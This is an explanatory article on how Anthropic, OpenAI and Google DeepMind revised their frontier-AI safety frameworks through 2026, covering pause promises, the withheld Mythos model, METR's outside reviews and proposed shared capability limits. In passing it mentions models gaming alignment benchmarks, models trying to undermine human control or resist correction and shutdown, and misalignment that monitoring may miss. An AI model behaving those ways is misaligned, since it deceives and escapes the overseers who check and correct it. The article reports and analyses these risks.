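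Refusing also brought Anthropic customers. The boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. Government lawyers later cited reports of strong revenue growth in the spring to argue that the designation had not harmed the company's reputation. Judge Lin gave this little weight, because her injunction was protecting Anthropic by then. The growth may also have had little to do with the dispute. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so useful for cybersecurity that White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it.

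Anthropic kept its two bans despite a real loss. It had an injunction, public support and a product the government still wanted, and few companies could count on all three. A smaller supplier that gets most of its revenue from military contractors might not survive the months it takes to get a ruling. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and Google signed its own classified agreement while the designation under the 2018 law was in force. Unless the full appeals court reverses the September ruling, a defence secretary can lawfully impose that designation on a supplier for openly insisting on limits in its contract.

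## Limits on which models are trained and released

On 24 February 2026, two days before it publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic withdrew a promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks, which also take careless rivals into account. Later in 2026, Anthropic withheld one model from the public and delayed training another, though its framework apparently required neither.

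### From a fear to a rule

A framework starts with something its developer fears, such as a model that helps a few people make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and its predecessors turn that fear into a rule roughly as follows:

1. The threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
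2. Staff test whether a model has reached it, first with quick tests of biological knowledge and sometimes with a trial in a real laboratory.
3. A model that may have reached the threshold needs safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model's weights.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence and the safeguards are good enough.
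5. If a safeguard is missing, the company delays training or release until it is ready.

The tests are a weak point. When Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0, it explained that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. Laboratory trials give better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

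Tests for loss of control are even less developed. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. When the tests are this uncertain, the fourth step decides most cases, and the executives who take it are also responsible for revenue.

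The fifth step is the one that can cost a company money, and Anthropic has changed it the most.

### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy let the company loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By 2025, a single careless rival could be enough reason to loosen them.

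| Version | Date | Main change to what the policy required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps that commitment, but replaces many specific tests and safeguards with general standards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires security against sophisticated insiders at the third safety level |
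| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the general promise to pause with company plans, recommendations for the industry and commitments that depend on rivals |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated AI research |

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026).

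Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then wait until it can do the same.

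Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. The policy then lets Anthropic go ahead if it explains publicly why the benefits justify the risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the danger that rivals already pose. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it no longer promises to pause whatever its rivals do, and the narrower promise it kept may never apply.

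### The argument over the change

Anthropic mainly argues that one company's pause could make the world less safe. If the most careful developer stopped while others continued, careless developers would determine how fast AI advances, and the one that stopped could no longer study the most advanced models. Anthropic also argues that it could not have met its own later standards alone. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

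Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. But its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case for action, and the American government was more interested in competitiveness. In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

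These are reasonable objections to pausing alone, but most of them were just as valid in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic also removed the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and keeping up with competitors. It concedes in the policy that the situation it describes, in which a responsible developer pauses while reckless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's staff and its critics disagree about how firm the promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by an Anthropic employee, notes that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One critic commented on the post that employees had told him more than a dozen times that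 the policy did bind the company and that he should hold it to account. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. But the old policy did make Anthropic build filters against biological weapons, and they were ready in May 2025 for the first model that needed them. Those who concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything therefore go too far. Anthropic says the burden of the filters was reasonable, so the promise worked while it was fairly easy to keep.

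The dates of the smaller revisions support the critics. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It revised the threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026, a week before the assessment date for its next risk report. Each change had a technical reason. For example, Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk of biological misuse. But a company that changes its rules just before they apply will usually find a technical reason, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting the rules or weakening them.

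California's law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but it may not help much here because Anthropic addresses it through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It scored models from low to critical on four dangers, and OpenAI could release only those that scored medium or below after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework. It stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, leaving political manipulation to its usage policies, and kept only two levels, "High" and "Critical". A High model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could open up entirely new routes, and needs them during development. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development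 of a Critical model until it has worked out what those safeguards are.

The 2025 text also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

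The last condition is weaker than it sounds. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI's scored 90. If a rival released a similar model with safeguards that scored 40, OpenAI could in principle drop to 41 and still be more protective. A third company with the same clause could then cite both to justify weakening its own safeguards. The requirement to judge overall risk should prevent most such reductions, but OpenAI makes that judgment itself. The public announcement is the more useful condition, because outsiders would at least learn of the change.

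Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" and sets earlier warning points so that the company can prepare before a model reaches them. The second version, released the day Google deleted its weapons pledge, recommended a level of security for each capability. The third, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation and the danger that a model might resist being corrected or shut down. It also extended safety reviews to some models that Google uses only internally, which matters because a model can help build its successor without going on sale.

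| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with a threshold | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Those three, plus nuclear weapons, manipulation and misaligned AI |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a safety group; a board committee can reverse them | Internal governance bodies |
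| If safeguards are missing | Publish the gap; delay in two situations | Hold back release at High; halt development at Critical | Hold back release until reviewers accept the safety case |
| What a careless rival changes | Anthropic may go ahead, with extra approval | OpenAI may lower its requirements | Google's use of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar rules |

OpenAI's text is now the firmest of the three on stopping development, but its threshold for self-improvement is also the highest. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to speed up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling.

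### Keeping Mythos from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser, and attackers could have used it to find flaws too. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and groups that maintain essential open-source software, so they could fix the flaws first. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

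The Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require Anthropic to withhold the model. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said in the documents accompanying the model that the policy was not the reason for its decision. The company's most prominent refusal to release a model therefore came from its leaders' judgment at the time.

Anthropic gave up revenue by not selling its best model, Mythos, to everyone, but nobody outside the company knows how much. It charged its partners about five times as much for Mythos as for its best public model, and it might have struggled to supply enough computing power for a general release. The restricted launch was also good publicity, and it helped repair relations with the White House while the Pentagon dispute was in court.

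Competitors limited how long the refusal could matter. Within about a week OpenAI was offering a model specialised in cybersecurity to vetted defenders. Anthropic itself was selling more capable models by 9 November, when it launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *Announcements*. Even a few months' delay can help defenders repair software before attackers get the same tool, but the refusal would have achieved less against a danger that nobody can patch.

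### An outside check on Anthropic's risk report

Version 3.0 replaced part of the old promise with disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models, and it sometimes has to have the report reviewed by outsiders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued among other things that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that Anthropic was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

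METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

That reassurance is only temporary, since the next models will be more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

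The review was fairly light. The three reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it didn't and made no redactions. According to a Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), METR has had better access since 15 October, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same use of internal systems as its own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis.

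Anthropic can still redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence behind them.

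### Reaching the threshold for automated research

The second assessment concerned the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose track of it. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, so models improve by a factor of nine. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a factor of 81.

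The August report put the acceleration at less than double. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

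On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing, only four months after the July revision, counts against some critics' suspicion that the revision was meant to postpone this declaration. But Anthropic made the declaration in an amendment to its share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

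Under the 2025 version, reaching such a threshold would have triggered required safeguards, and a pause if they weren't ready. Under the current one, Anthropic has a list of things it plans to do:

- ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
- complete records of its AI development, which AI systems search for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by employees or models;
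- systematic checks of its models' alignment;
- internal tests of its safeguards that find more weaknesses than its paid outside testers do;
- risk reports on all of this, with outside review.

Anthropic treats its more detailed roadmap as a set of public goals that it grades itself on, rather than as firm commitments. It has met some of these goals, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished the internal testing goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. A goal like this is useful, and engineers can meet it without delaying any product. It is not yet clear from the roadmap what Anthropic would do if a goal conflicted with a launch.

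### Two resignations

Some employees had lost confidence in these arrangements by then. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade but considered current models low-risk. The two seem to disagree mainly about whether working at Anthropic is a sensible response to the danger.

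David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Robinson was well placed to know whether test results affected launches, and people who leave a job at a leading AI company usually give up a lot of money. But "broken" doesn't identify a rule that OpenAI broke, and the company's reply is just as general. Cotra gives that reply some support by noting that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety that autumn. They did so after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, which the controls Robinson had worked on had not prevented.

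### Six weeks without a new training run

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company decided to require better security and alignment before training these models, and that no incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the essay followed one in September that called for a slowdown.

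Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Smaller-scale research continues. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wrote that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay.

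Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. But Anthropic had the money to wait. Its share sale 11 days earlier had raised more than $81 billion, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86*. It was also under pressure from a public statement criticising the risks it was taking, which more than 1,000 people eventually signed.

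The training delay probably hurts Anthropic much more than it affects the world. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. A likely reason is that other companies keep training and Anthropic keeps doing research, so it can start in January with better methods and make up some of the lost progress. The estimate depends on many uncertain inputs, but the true figure would have to be several times larger for the delay to postpone these capabilities by much.

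A few days could still be worth having if Anthropic's security improves in that time, since nobody could control a stolen model. The delay is also evidence about whether Anthropic will slow down on its own. In October, Mowshowitz had read its share prospectus as saying that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but a month later it slowed down alone. A later post, Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives the company only partial credit, because he thinks it sometimes does the right thing when that means giving something up and sometimes doesn't.

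Amodei hopes that rivals will copy good practices in a "Race to the Top". He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies usually then became more interested in it. Mowshowitz objects that this works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which also encourages others to build more powerful AI faster. The mechanism is also better suited to practices that are easy to copy, since a rival can hire a safety team to attract staff without losing six weeks.

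### Limits that rivals share

Companies fear losing to rivals because each does better by continuing than by waiting, whatever the others do. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to wait for better safeguards. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for them.

| | Rival waits | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 8 for each | 2 for the company, 10 for the rival |
| Company continues | 10 for the company, 2 for the rival | 5 for each |

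If the rival waits, the company gets 10 by continuing and 8 by waiting. If the rival continues, it gets 5 by continuing and 2 by waiting. Both therefore continue and get 5, although each would get 8 if both waited. An agreement makes each company's wait conditional on the other's, so neither ends up with 2 by waiting alone. The agreement works only if each company can check that the other is waiting.

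OpenAI made such a proposal on the day Amodei published his essay. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

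The limits need a common measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in two the first time and one in eight the second, the average (the square root of their product) is one in four, and the model's perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it is a single number and has fallen fairly steadily as models have grown.

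Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a company could make its model worse at predicting the test passages without making it worse at anything else.

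Kaplan's other, more worrying objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at, say, breaking into computers, with little change in how well it predicts text. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore encourage the kind of training that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed in the autumn to improve safety.

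Both companies now say they want shared limits, but they disagree about which measure to use. They could combine perplexity with tests of specific skills and a cap on computing power, though each addition gives them more to disagree about. Evaluators working inside each company could check compliance, as METR's staff have started to do at Anthropic. Competition law may hinder a private deal between rivals, which is one reason to prefer legislation. Amodei wants a law that includes limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

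An agreement among American companies would also leave out their Chinese competitors. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If American companies paused for longer than that without China's participation, they would again fear losing, which the agreement was meant to prevent. Amodei's plan includes both coordination with China on safety and continued controls on chip exports.
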